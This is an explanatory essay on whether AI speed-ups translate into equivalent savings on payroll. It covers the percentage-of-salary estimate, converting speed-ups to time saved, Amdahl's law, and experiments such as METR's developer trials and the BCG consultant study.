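# When AI makes workers a given percentage faster, do employers gain the same percentage of pay?

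## The percentage-of-salary estimate and what it assumes

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot draft text, write computer code, summarise documents and answer questions. Employers buy them largely to get more work out of the same people, so they need a way to estimate how much money faster work is worth. A common rule of thumb is that a tool that makes workers 20% faster is worth 20% of what the employer spends on those workers. Investors, consultants and software companies all use versions of this salary-based estimate, whether to judge a subscription of a few hundred dollars or to estimate the size of a market in the trillions.

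The rule concerns productivity, which the National Academies define in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) as output per unit of input. In office work, the main input is workers' time. A firm whose staff produce more only because they work longer hours is no more productive.

As a formula, the estimate is

gain per year = speed-up × pay × number of workers

The speed-up is the rise in work done per hour. Pay means everything the employer spends on a worker, including wages, benefits and payroll taxes. If a firm has 100 workers who each cost it $100,000 a year, and it buys a tool that makes them 25% faster, the simple estimate of the gain is 25% of its $10 million payroll, or $2.5 million a year.

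### The estimate in use

The largest numbers come from estimates of market size. Appenzeller and Li (2025) wrote *The Trillion Dollar AI Software Development Stack* for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. They start with about 30 million software developers worldwide and suppose that each generates $100,000 of economic value a year, for a total of $3 trillion. Based on dozens of conversations with software companies and other large firms, they estimate that a simple coding assistant makes a developer about 20% more productive, which would be worth $600 billion a year. They then claim that the best deployments at least double productivity and so add the full $3 trillion, roughly the GDP of France.

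Appenzeller and Li cite developer counts ranging from 27 million to 47 million, and they describe the evidence for doubling as anecdotal. They also multiply by the value a developer generates, whereas the salary-based estimate uses pay. The two are equal only if developers generate exactly as much value as they are paid.

The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz (2023), in *How Much More Efficient Should a SaaS Startup Be When Using AI?*, estimates the gain for a single company that sells software by subscription. Engineers are 40% of staff and become 25% more productive, which adds 10 percentage points to the company's output. Junior salespeople are 10% of staff and gain 15%, and content marketers are 5% of staff and gain 30%, so each of these groups adds 1.5 points. The total is 13%, about half the engineers' gain, because 45% of staff get no speed-up. Tunguz weights each group by headcount.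 Weighting by pay would give a higher answer at any company where engineers are paid more than their colleagues.

By the end of 2025, Tunguz was using the same reasoning to ask what buyers should be willing to pay for an assistant. The calculation started from an OpenAI study in which AI saved the average white-collar worker 54 minutes a day. Median earnings for full-time workers in the United States were $1,165 a week, or $60,580 a year, which comes to $29.13 an hour over 2,080 working hours. An hour a day over 250 days is then worth $7,282 per worker. Subscriptions to the assistants in the comparison cost $240 to $480 a year, or 3% to 7% of that value. In Tunguz's experience, software vendors typically capture 10% to 15%. At those rates, a vendor could charge about $730 to $1,090 per worker and still leave most of the gain with the buyer.

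Rounding 54 minutes up to an hour adds 11% to the estimate, which would otherwise be about $6,550. But $29.13 is the median wage for the whole economy, which is lower than the median for white-collar workers, and it leaves out benefits and payroll taxes, so on balance $7,282 may well be too low as a measure of what the time costs. The weaker assumption is that the time saved is worth what it costs. If an employer could turn only a quarter of that daily hour into something useful, the value would fall to about $1,820, and a $360 Copilot subscription would cost a fifth of that.

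The most careful percentage-of-salary estimate, and the one most read in British newspapers, came from a survey by the London School of Economics (LSE) and the consulting firm Protiviti. Jolles and Lordan's *Bridging the Generational AI Gap* reports that employees who use AI at work save an average of 7.5 hours a week, or 20% of their working time, and values this at $17,930 a year per user. LSE's *AI boosts productivity by the equivalent of one workday per week* (2025) gave the public a figure of around £14,000.

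Jolles and Lordan describe the method in *Bridging the Generational AI Gap Appendix*. Between January and May 2025, they asked close to 2,000 AI users how many hours a week they believed AI saved them, and divided each answer by the hours that person worked. Respondents also picked a salary band. Jolles and Lordan multiplied the midpoint of each person's band by the share of time saved, so a midpoint of $100,000 and a reported time saving of 25% gave $25,000. They then averaged the results across all respondents.

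The estimate depends entirely on how much time people believe they save. Their answers range from one hour a week to 200, although a week has only 168 hours. One answer of 200 raises the average by only a tenth of an hour, but it suggests that some people gave the question little thought. The lower end of the range is a bigger problem. The smallest reported saving is one hour, so the average leaves out AI users who saved nothing or lost time correcting the tool's mistakes, which makes the estimate too high. Using salary before tax pulls the estimate down, because salary is less than total compensation.

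### Two ways to misread the percentage

Jolles and Lordan multiply pay by the percentage of time saved, while Appenzeller and Li multiply it by the percentage rise in productivity. These percentages differ for the same tool, and people often confuse them.

Suppose an analyst writes five reports in ten hours, two hours each. Working 20% faster, the analyst writes six reports in ten hours, and each takes an hour and forty minutes. The time per report has fallen by 20 minutes out of 120, or 16.7%. In general, if s is the speed-up across all of a person's work, then

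time saved = s ÷ (1 + s)

and, going back the other way, a speed-up equals the time saved divided by one minus the time saved.

| Speed-up | Time saved for the same work |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 20% | 16.7% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 33.3% |
| 100% | 50% |
| 300% | 75% |

For small speed-ups the gap is trivial. For large ones it is not, and it can lead even people who price software for a living astray. In 2024 Tunguz took up a claim by Microsoft and ServiceNow, a maker of business software, that their AI features raised productivity by about 50%. If rational buyers then cut their headcount by 50%, Tunguz reasoned, a vendor that charges by the seat would have to double its price to keep its revenue. But if 50% means half as much work again per hour, the same work takes two thirds of the people. Headcount falls by a third, and the price has to rise by half. (Tunguz doubted in a footnote that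 buyers would cut staff like this anyway, and expected most to put the gain into growth.)

The LSE survey found that workers saved 20% of their time, which on this conversion is a 25% speed-up, the same as in the example firm. The LSE method therefore values that firm's tool at 20% of its $10 million payroll, or $2.0 million, while the simple formula gives $2.5 million. If the firm keeps all its workers and sells the extra work, output rises by 25% and $2.5 million is the right figure to start from. If it has no use for extra work and cuts hours until output returns to its previous level, it saves only 20% of its payroll, or $2.0 million.

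Phrases such as "capturing wages" can also be misread. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market' is worth $30 trillion*, described a pitch that the AI developer was reportedly preparing for its stock market listing. A total addressable market is the revenue a company would have if it won every possible customer, and Anthropic reportedly counted all the work that AI models could do. Alex Brunicki, an investor, told Nolan that such a market is in effect the labour market for that work. Fred Hickey, an investment newsletter writer, thought the $30 trillion figure absurd, since US GDP is $32.5 trillion a year.

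A gain "worth 25% of wages" is measured against payroll but need not come out of it. At the example firm, it could be $2.5 million of extra sales, with every worker earning the same as before. Sometimes the gain does come from wages, as when a firm dismisses 20 of its 100 workers and cuts its payroll by $2 million. Who loses money, if anybody does, depends on what the firm does next.

### Why a saved hour might be worth its pay

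The rule of thumb has a respectable argument behind it, based on how employers decide how much labour to hire. Marginal revenue product is the extra revenue an employer earns from one more hour of a worker's labour. Suppose an hour of a translator's time costs a translation agency $50, everything included. The agency's best clients bring in $90 for an hour of work, the next best $70, and so on. The agency adds hours as long as the next one brings in more than $50. When it stops, marginal revenue product equals pay.

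Now a tool frees one hour a week. The agency can cut that hour and save $50, or keep paying for it and take the next client on the list, who will bring in slightly less than $50. Either way the hour is worth about $50. The method's main appeal is that an outsider can estimate this value from the payroll alone, without knowing which option the agency chose or anything about its clients.

The formula can be derived from the employer's profit. Let A be the work done per hour, L the number of hours, w the pay per hour, and R(AL) the revenue from the work. Leaving other costs aside, profit is R(AL) − wL. If the employer has chosen L to maximize profit, then A × R′(AL) = w, meaning that marginal revenue product equals pay. If A then rises by a small fraction s, profit rises by s × A × L × R′(AL). Because A × R′(AL) = w, this equals s × w × L, which is the speed-up times pay per worker times the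 number of workers. Adjusting hours afterward adds almost nothing, because L was already close to its best value.

That derivation depends heavily on the speed-up being small. A 25% speed-up frees a day a week for every worker at the example firm, and to fill those days the firm might have to take on clients far down its list.

Transport economists have dealt with much the same problem as valuing time saved by AI for decades, because governments need to value the hours that a faster road or railway saves people travelling on business. They have traditionally valued each hour at what it costs the employer. *Working while travelling*, a paper on appraising transport projects in Australia, explains that firms hire until the value of the marginal product equals the wage plus on-costs (the other costs of employing someone). On that basis, an hour of a bus driver's time was worth $28.36 in 2014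 Australian dollars.

Wardman, Batley and colleagues (2013), in *Valuation of Travel Time Savings for Business Travellers*, a review for the UK Department for Transport, set out five conditions for this method:

- the markets for goods and labour are competitive;
- employers can use time in pieces of any size;
- all the time released goes into work and none into leisure;
- people get no work done while they travel;
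- employees dislike travelling exactly as much as they dislike working.

Only the condition about working on the train is specific to transport. The others apply to AI with little change. The one about pieces of time is especially relevant, because a tool that saves a worker six minutes ten times a day may not free up a usable hour.

Wardman and colleagues also examine the Hensher equation, which gives some of these conditions numerical values. The main part of the employer's gain from a saved hour is (1 − r − pq) times the marginal revenue product, where r is the share of the saved time that the employee keeps as leisure, p is the share of the saved travel time in which the employee would have been working anyway, and q is how productive that work is compared with work at a desk. If employees keep 30% of the time, and would have worked for 20% of it at half their usual pace, the employer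 gets 60% of the simple figure. The full equation then adds the employee's own benefit, including the value of the leisure. Wardman and colleagues conclude that the equation suits self-employed people best, because they receive both the employer's and the employee's benefits.

*How should business travel time savings be valued?* (Wardman, Batley, Laird and colleagues, 2015) compares the methods at greater length and concludes that the wage-based approach is not a suitable basis for valuing business travel time. That conclusion is about travel, where laptops have made one of the conditions plainly false. But the field has used this kind of estimate the longest, so its conclusion is a good reason to check each condition before applying the same calculation to AI.

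### What has to be true

For the example firm to gain $2.5 million, seven things have to hold.

1. The speed-up is real. Workers do get 25% more done in an hour, at the same quality, and do not merely feel faster. The LSE figure rests on the feeling; experiments can measure the work itself.
2. The speed-up covers the whole job. If the tool speeds up only drafting, and drafting takes 40% of the week, then a 25% speed-up in drafting saves 20% of that 40%. This is 8% of all hours, and the simple estimate should fall from $2.5 million to less than $0.9 million.
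3. The firm uses the hours saved. They go into work that somebody wants, or the firm stops paying for them. They do not disappear into longer lunches or a less frantic Friday.
4. An hour is worth its pay. This is the equality of marginal revenue product and pay, and it can fail in either direction. Where an employer faces little competition for staff, it can pay people less than they bring in, and a saved hour is then worth more than the formula allows.
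5. Prices hold. The firm's rivals can buy the same tool, and its clients know that the work now takes less time. If fees fall by as much as costs do, the firm has run faster to stay where it was.
6. Pay holds. Workers who have become more productive do not ask for a raise, or ask and do not get it.
7. The tool costs little. On Tunguz's range of 10% to 15% for the vendor's usual share, the example firm would pay $250,000 to $375,000 a year for a tool worth $2.5 million. Appenzeller and Li expect less in the long run. In their view pricing software against the human labour it replaces works only in young markets, and the price eventually falls towards the cost of supplying one more unit.

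The size of the gain depends on whether the speed-up is real, how much of the job it affects, what happens to the saved hours and what an hour is worth. Prices, pay and the cost of the tool determine how the gain is divided among the employer, its workers, its customers and the AI vendor. The percentage-of-salary estimate counts all of it as the employer's. The National Academies doubt that the benefits of AI will be widely shared across the economy unless institutions and policy change, though they mean shared among people generally, not between a firm and its clients.

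Part of the supposed gain may also go to nobody. If an analyst at the example firm finishes a report on Tuesday, then sits idle until a manager reads it on Friday, no one gains money or free time.

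## Measuring how much faster AI makes knowledge workers

To measure how much faster a tool makes someone, a researcher needs to know how long the same person would have taken to do the same work without it. Nobody can observe that time, because a consultant who has just written a market analysis with ChatGPT, for example, cannot go back and write it for the first time without ChatGPT. Each method of measuring a speed-up is a way of estimating that time.

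### Four ways to estimate the missing time

In a randomised experiment, researchers use a lottery to decide who gets the tool, or which tasks a person may use it for. With enough people or tasks, the two groups are alike in everything except the tool, so a large difference in speed must come from the tool. One weakness is that researchers often choose short, tidy tasks that fit into an hour or two. People given the tool may ignore it, and people not given it may find it elsewhere or drop out. Output also varies so much from week to week that even a trial with thousands of people can give an imprecise estimate.

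Companies rarely assign software at random, but they often introduce it in stages. If some teams get the tool in March and the rest in June, researchers can compare the two groups in the months between. They usually compare how much each group's output changed, a method called difference-in-differences. If output rises by 12% in the teams with the tool and by 4% in the teams still waiting, they attribute the difference of 8 percentage points to the tool. The method fails if the groups' output would have changed by different amounts anyway, for example because managers gave the tool to their most enthusiastic team first.

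A survey can cover any occupation, including those whose output nobody can count. But respondents have to guess how long their work would have taken without AI. In the LSE survey, they compared a week they only partly remembered with a hypothetical week without AI.

AI vendors can also count what people do with their products. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, analysed OpenAI's records of 17.4 million messages that staff at 1,764 organisations sent through ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for employers. The logs record the number of messages and active users, the kind of task, and the amount of text the model wrote. That amount grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, partly because new customers joined. Researchers can't calculate a speed-up from such logs, because they don't record how long a job took or what happened to the draft, and they leave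 out anyone who uses a personal account. They do show whether people used the tool, which survey respondents may misremember.

### Early experiments on writing, law, code and customer support

In the best-known early experiment, published in 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang tested ChatGPT on professional writing with 453 professionals. ChatGPT cut the time per task by roughly 40% and raised quality by about 18%, according to Fruits and Stout's 2026 research review for the International Center for Law & Economics, *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*. The people who wrote worst at the start gained most. Doing the same work in 40% less time means working 67% faster.

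In 2025, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which law students did legal work using either a system that looks up legal sources before it answers or a general-purpose reasoning model. Both tools made the students' documents clearer, better organised and deeper in analysis. The look-up system reduced citation errors, while the reasoning model improved the analysis more. Fruits and Stout give the gain in speed as 50% to 130%, which must mean work done per hour and so corresponds to a time saving of 33% to 57%. The students worked on set assignments, which differ from the work of lawyers who have clients, colleagues and court deadlines.

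In another early study, Sida Peng and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to build a basic web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, finished in 56% less time. That is a speed-up of 126%, though most later papers call it "56% faster". In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex task of the kind a large company sets, and found that three AI features cut the time by about 21%, a speed-up of 27%. Their confidence interval, the range of true effects that fits the data, was wide. They also warned that a lab result on Google's own tools in the summer of 2024 might not hold for other tools or later years.

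Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support agents doing their ordinary jobs at a Fortune 500 company during the staggered rollout of an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour, which means they spent 13% less time on each issue. Customer satisfaction held steady, and fewer of the newer agents quit. Support work suits this kind of study unusually well because call centres already count issues and hours. Few employers could measure the output of lawyers or marketing managers this way.

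### When faster work is worse work

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, a management consulting firm. They made up about 7% of its individual-contributor consulting staff. The experiment randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4 (OpenAI's best model in spring 2023), or with GPT-4 and a short course in how to instruct it. It tested both tasks that AI did well and a task that it did badly.

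About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe, in 18 steps from brainstorming to a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could handle such steps. Consultants with AI reached the final step in 25% less time, which made them about a third faster. They also completed 12% more of the steps. Graders who did not know who had used AI scored the AI users' answers about 32% higher.

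The other half had to tell a fictional chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential. They had a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes that changed its meaning. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand. The share fell to 70.6% with GPT-4 and to 60% with GPT-4 and the course. Consultants with GPT-4 alone took 18% less time than those without AI, and those who also had the course took 30% less.

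If the researchers had only timed this task, they would have reported speed-ups of 22% and 44% for the two AI groups. But the consultants using AI also made more mistakes, which cancelled nearly all of that gain. Consultants without AI produced 1.35 right answers per hour of work, and those in both AI groups produced about 1.37. Even this comparison favors AI, because it treats a wrong recommendation as merely useless, when a client might spend millions acting on it. Graders who had not been told the right answer also rated the recommendations written with AI 18% to 25% higher for coherence, so a hurried manager might well have trusted them more.

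Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose this one case because GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong, so the result shows that AI can do this kind of damage but not how often it does. Current models are far stronger than GPT-4 was in 2023. But the consultants could not tell which task GPT-4 would get wrong, and employers face the same problem with any model that is good at most of a job.

### From the lab to the office

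The largest set of workplace experiments covers software developers. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines three trials of GitHub Copilot that companies ran on their own staff: 1,746 developers at Microsoft, 320 at the consulting firm Accenture, and 3,054 at an unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer. After exclusions, 4,867 developers remained. The trials took place in 2022 and 2023, when Copilot mostly completed code as people typed.

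The researchers counted pull requests, which are bundles of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review. Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more of them per week, with an uncertainty range of about 6% to 46%. The estimates by company were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer. *Management Science* has since published the paper with the same 26% figure. A second Accenture trial collapsed when layoffs hit 42% of its participants. Including it, which requires some guesswork about who had used Copilot, lowers the overall estimate to 21%.

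The 26% applies to developers who used the tool, and many did not. In the first two weeks at Microsoft, 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot signed up, and across the three companies 30% to 40% never tried it. Comparing all developers who got the offer with those who did not therefore understates how much the tool helped its users. To correct for this, the researchers in effect divide the difference in output by the difference in use. During the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, developers with the offer completed 3.9% more pull requests, and the offer raised use by an average of about 18 percentage points. Dividing 3.9% by 0.18 gives a gain of about 22% for users. The 26% comes from a longer period and gives more weight to weeks with a big gap in use between the two groups. This method assumes that the offer has no effect on the output of developers who ignore it.

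The figure not divided by uptake may be the relevant one for an employer who pays for a licence per head. Across Microsoft and Accenture, offering developers Copilot raised output by an estimated 4.7%, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. At the example firm, the simple formula turns a 4.7% speed-up into $470,000, compared with $2.6 million for the 26% speed-up estimated from the same trials. Cui and colleagues caution against forecasting from the trials' early uptake, since far more developers use such tools now.

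A speed-up on one task can be much larger than the gain across a whole job. GitHub Copilot made developers 126% faster on the self-contained exercise in the web-server experiment, but in these trials it raised weekly output by about 26% among those who used it and about 5% across everyone who had access. The comparison is rough because the measures differ. But lab participants have to attempt the assigned task, while developers at work also attend meetings, read other people's code and decide what to build. Cui and colleagues note that time saved on coding may not all go into more coding.

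### Who gains most

Less experienced and lower-performing workers usually gain more. *What is really happening to jobs?* (Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, 2026) reports that novices and less-skilled agents in the customer-support study resolved 30% more issues per hour. The most skilled agents did not speed up, and the quality of their answers fell slightly. At Microsoft, Copilot raised the output of newer developers by 27% to 39%, depending on the measure, and that of longer-serving ones by 8% to 13%, although the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. At Boston Consulting Group, both the stronger and the weaker half of consultants improved on the shoe tasks, and the weaker half improved more.

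A likely reason is that the assistant offers everyone the sort of answer a good colleague would give, which helps most when the worker would not have thought of it. It may distract the best workers. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba in which AI cut response times by about 12% in the lowest of five groups of customer-service agents. It lengthened response times by about 9% in the highest group, and more of those agents' customers came back within ten minutes.

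In one exception to this pattern, weaker small-business owners in Kenya earned less with an AI adviser than without it, according to SIEPR, because they acted on generic advice that did not suit their business. It is easier to make good use of an assistant that drafts replies than one that recommends strategy.

The percentage-of-salary estimate can be too high if it multiplies the average speed-up by total payroll, because the workers who speed up most are often the lowest paid. Suppose the example firm has 50 juniors who cost $60,000 each and become 30% faster, and 50 seniors who cost $140,000 each and do not speed up. The average speed-up is 15%, and 15% of the $10 million payroll is $1.5 million. But the juniors' payroll is only $3 million, and 30% of that is $0.9 million, so the estimate based on the average overstates the gain by two thirds.

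### The trial in which AI slowed developers down

In 2025, Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, published a trial whose result surprised the participants and the experts its researchers had polled. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) was designed to avoid two weaknesses of earlier work. Exercises such as the basic web server are unlike most programming, and they probably resemble many examples in the models' training data. Studies of real work often count pull requests or lines of code, which can rise without anyone getting more done.

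Researchers recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the projects were ten years old and had more than a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years. Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Because the developers listed the tasks before the coin flip, AI could not change what counted as a task.

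METR paid the developers $150 an hour. When they could use AI, most of them used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. These models were among the best available between February and June 2025. The developers typically recorded their screens, and they reported how long they spent on each task, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took them 2.0 hours each on average. Tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer. Before starting, the developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Economists had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%. Afterward, the developers still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time.

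That belief happens to match the 20% in the LSE survey. If the example firm's staff were like these developers, a survey would lead the firm to expect a gain of $2.5 million, but its staff would actually do 16% less work per hour. By the same formula, that is a loss of $1.6 million.

To find out where the time went, the researchers labelled what developers were doing in the recordings, about ten seconds at a time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing instructions for the AI, waiting, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

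Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it when it did not help. They already knew the code extremely well, which left less for AI to add. The projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-serving contributors have. A developer starting a small project from scratch would face few of these problems, and the researchers warned against concluding that AI does not speed up most programmers. They also expected better models to change the result, perhaps soon.

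Developers produced 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work on the tasks where AI was allowed. A study that measured productivity in lines of code would have reported a large gain. This matters for interpreting every study that counts output.

### Felt speed and measured speed

The developers in METR's trial were reasonably good at forecasting how long each task would take, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, both with AI and without it. But they misjudged how much difference AI made. Looking back on the trial, METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers".

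An employer cannot correct for this by subtracting a standard amount from what workers report, because workers can underestimate the gain as well as overestimate it. In the web-server experiment, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), developers guessed that Copilot had made them about 35% more productive, well below the 56% cut in time that the researchers measured. People underrated AI tools on this short exercise but overrated them on hard work in code they knew well.

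Trends in output are a poor check on such impressions without a comparison group. *Evolving with AI* (2026) surveyed developers and also examined logs of their typing. In the survey, 82.3% said AI had raised their productivity. In the logs, developers who used AI typed more over time, but so did those who did not. Only the difference between the two trends could be due to AI, and typing is a doubtful measure of productivity.

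To improve on the usual survey question, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and founders, how much faster AI made them and, separately, how much more valuable their work had become. The survey ran between February and April 2026. The median answer on speed was three times as fast, while the median answers on value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a week, even if the project barely needs it.

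METR doubted even the lower figures. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. METR also reviewed seven people who claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample probably overrepresents enthusiastic users. The survey's wording is useful to employers because asking how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI comes closer to measuring financial value than asking how much faster the work felt.

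### Trials of AI agents

Most of these experiments tested tools that complete a line of code or answer a question. Since 2025, many developers have moved to agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which take an instruction and then edit files, run commands and correct some of their own mistakes. In May 2026, the literature review in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) still listed only studies of the older type of tool.

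METR started a new trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks, many of them with agents. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers now took 18% less time with AI, a speed-up of 22%, and the new ones took 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with no effect. The range for the returning developers ran from 38% less time to 9% more. The original slowdown was uncertain too, with a range from 2% to 39% more time.

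METR regards the new numbers as unreliable and probably too low, because developers' growing preference for working with AI interfered with its method. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% left out some tasks that they did not want to do without AI, and these were presumably the tasks where AI helped most. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged participation. Finally, people who run an agent often do something else while it works, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

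Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft engineers after the company gave them Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, AI agents that developers run by typing commands. They compared engineers who started using an agent in the first full week of January 2026 with a forecast of those engineers' output without one, based on the output of colleagues who never used an agent. Over the next four months, the adopters merged 24% more pull requests than forecast, with a range from 14.5% to 33.7%. (Merging a pull request adds its changes to the finished code.) The gain showed no clear sign of fading. To check their method, the researchers repeated the calculation as if the agents had arrived in October 2025 and, as expected, found no effect.

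The study did not assign the tool at random, and engineers who rushed to try it may have been more productive that spring anyway. Counting merged pull requests also makes people look more productive if they split their work into smaller pieces. The researchers disclose that they work for Microsoft, which sells these tools. However, the engineers already had older versions of Copilot, so the 24% gain is in addition to any gain from those.

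Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers merged 15% more in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks without one, and 50% more in weeks when they used one on five days or more. Cause and effect are harder to separate here because a week free of meetings, for example, gives an engineer more time both to use the agent and to merge code.

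These results do not overturn METR's 2025 trial, which measured particular models on particular work, but they make it a poor guide to the tools employers are buying now. METR thinks developers likely gained more speed from AI in early 2026 than a year before, though it cannot say how much. No one has shown that better models make people better at judging their own speed, so self-reported speedups in a survey from late 2026 still need the same caution.

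### The usual range

Fruits and Stout say the experiments found that AI cut the time a task takes by 15% to more than 50%. This range mixes units, because the 15% matches the customer-support result, which is a rise in issues per hour. Converting all the results to the same two measures makes the results easier to compare.

| Work and tool | Change in time for the same work | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
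| Professional writing, ChatGPT | −40% | 67% |
| Law students' assignments, two tools | −33% to −57% | 50% to 130% |
| Customer support, AI assistant | −13% | 15% |
| Consultants, steps that suited GPT-4 | −25% | 34% |
| Consultants, misleading case | −18% to −30% | 22% to 44%, with more wrong answers |
| Basic web server, GitHub Copilot | −56% | 126% |
| Complex task at Google | −21% | 27% |
| Developers' weekly output, Copilot users | −21% | 26% |
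| Experienced developers, early 2025 | +19% | −16% |
| Experienced developers, late 2025 | −4% to −18% | 4% to 22% |
| Microsoft engineers, agents in 2026 | −19% | 24% |

The biggest gains were in studies that used set exercises. When people did their own jobs, the average speed-up was between 15% and 26%, apart from METR's two trials. That is close to the 20% in the usual salary-based estimate, so 20% is a reasonable guess for people who use AI on work that suits it. It is a weaker guess for an employer's whole staff, because support agents spend most of their day on the work the researchers measured, while lawyers and managers do not.

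The choice of tasks can push the result in either direction, and two trials used tasks that don't fairly represent a normal week's work. At Boston Consulting Group, researchers screened the 18 shoe tasks to make sure that GPT-4 could do them, which favours AI. In METR's second trial, developers withheld the tasks where they expected AI to help most, which makes AI look less helpful.

### Testing a speed-up before paying for it

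An employer that wants its own figure needs a comparison group, and the simplest way to get one is to give out the first licences by lottery. The trial needs more people than most managers expect. Before the Copilot trial, Microsoft's developers averaged 0.86 pull requests a week, with a standard deviation (typical spread) of 1.49. With 50 such developers in each group, the margin of error would be about ±70% of average output after one week and about ±20% at best after twelve, so the firm could barely detect a 25% speed-up. Randomly assigning AI to tasks instead of people gives a more precise estimate with a small staff, because it compares each worker's output with and without AI.

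Staff should record their time as they finish each task. Asking them at the end of the quarter how much time they saved would repeat the mistake in METR's trial. When people use agents and do several things at once, time per task means little, so it is better to count what each person finishes in a month.

Someone who does not know which pieces involved AI should then score the quality of the results, judging both whether the work is correct and how well it reads. The choice of grader can change the measured gain a good deal. On the shoe tasks, human graders scored consultants with AI 30% to 34% higher than those without, while GPT-4's scores for the same answers were 17% to 19% higher.

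The trial should also use the version of the tool that the firm intends to buy. Ali Merali's 2024 experiment with 300 professional translators, which Fruits and Stout describe, compared models trained with different amounts of computing power. Each tenfold increase cut the time per task by 12.3%. A vendor's study may therefore understate the time the firm would save if it tested last year's model, or overstate it if it tested a more expensive model than the firm will buy.

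It is best to run the test early. Microsoft had to end its Copilot trial ahead of schedule because developers in the comparison group were asking for the tool, and by late 2025 METR was struggling to find developers who would work without AI even for pay.

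## From a faster task to more finished work

A tool that speeds up drafting does not speed up meetings, phone calls or checking, so the gain over a whole week depends on how many hours the worker spends drafting.

Let s now stand for the share of hours the tool touches, and let k be the speed multiple on those hours, so that a 25% speed-up means k = 1.25. Call the week's work 1. The untouched part still takes 1 − s, and the touched part, which used to take s, takes s/k. If the worker fills the time saved with more of the same mix of work, output over a full week rises by a factor of

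1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

Suppose again that the example firm's staff spend 40% of their week drafting, and that the tool makes drafting 25% faster. Drafting then takes 0.32 of a week instead of 0.4. The other work still takes 0.6, so a week's work takes 0.92 of a week. Dividing 1 by 0.92 gives 1.087, so staff finish 8.7% more work in the same time. On the firm's payroll, that is worth $870,000 a year.

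Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors do little for a program if part of it has to run one step at a time. The table gives the gain in output for a few combinations.

| Share of hours touched | 25% faster | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% | 5.3% | 9.9% | 11% |
| 40% | 8.7% | 25% | 56% | 67% |
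| 80% | 19% | 67% | 257% | 400% |

A tool that only helps with drafting would have to double drafting speed to raise the firm's total output by 25%. Once a tool is very fast, further speed adds little. If a tool speeds up work that takes 40% of hours, going from ten times as fast to instant raises the output gain from 56% to 67%. Extending the ten-times tool to work that takes 80% of hours raises the gain to 257%.

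The share s also depends on how many people use the tool. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) surveyed 1,106 employed adults about ten common work tasks. Among workers who perform a given task, between 25% and 57% used AI for it, depending on the task. If only half the example firm's staff draft with AI, s falls from 40% to 20% and the gain falls from 8.7% to 4.2%.

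AI also creates work. Lukas Mann, an economist at Arizona State University, says in *How much of your job will AI take over?* (McKay, 2026) that he now spends much less time writing code and much more time checking it. Timed experiments usually include the user's own checking, so k already accounts for it, but they seldom include colleagues' time. According to Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*, engineers sometimes have to help co-workers who have produced half-working software with AI, and some open-source projects report a rise in poor AI-written submissions that take up their core developers' time. If such help and checking added 3% to the example firm's hours, the week's work would take 0.95 of a week, and the gain would shrink from 8.7% to 5.3%.

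### When one stage waits for another

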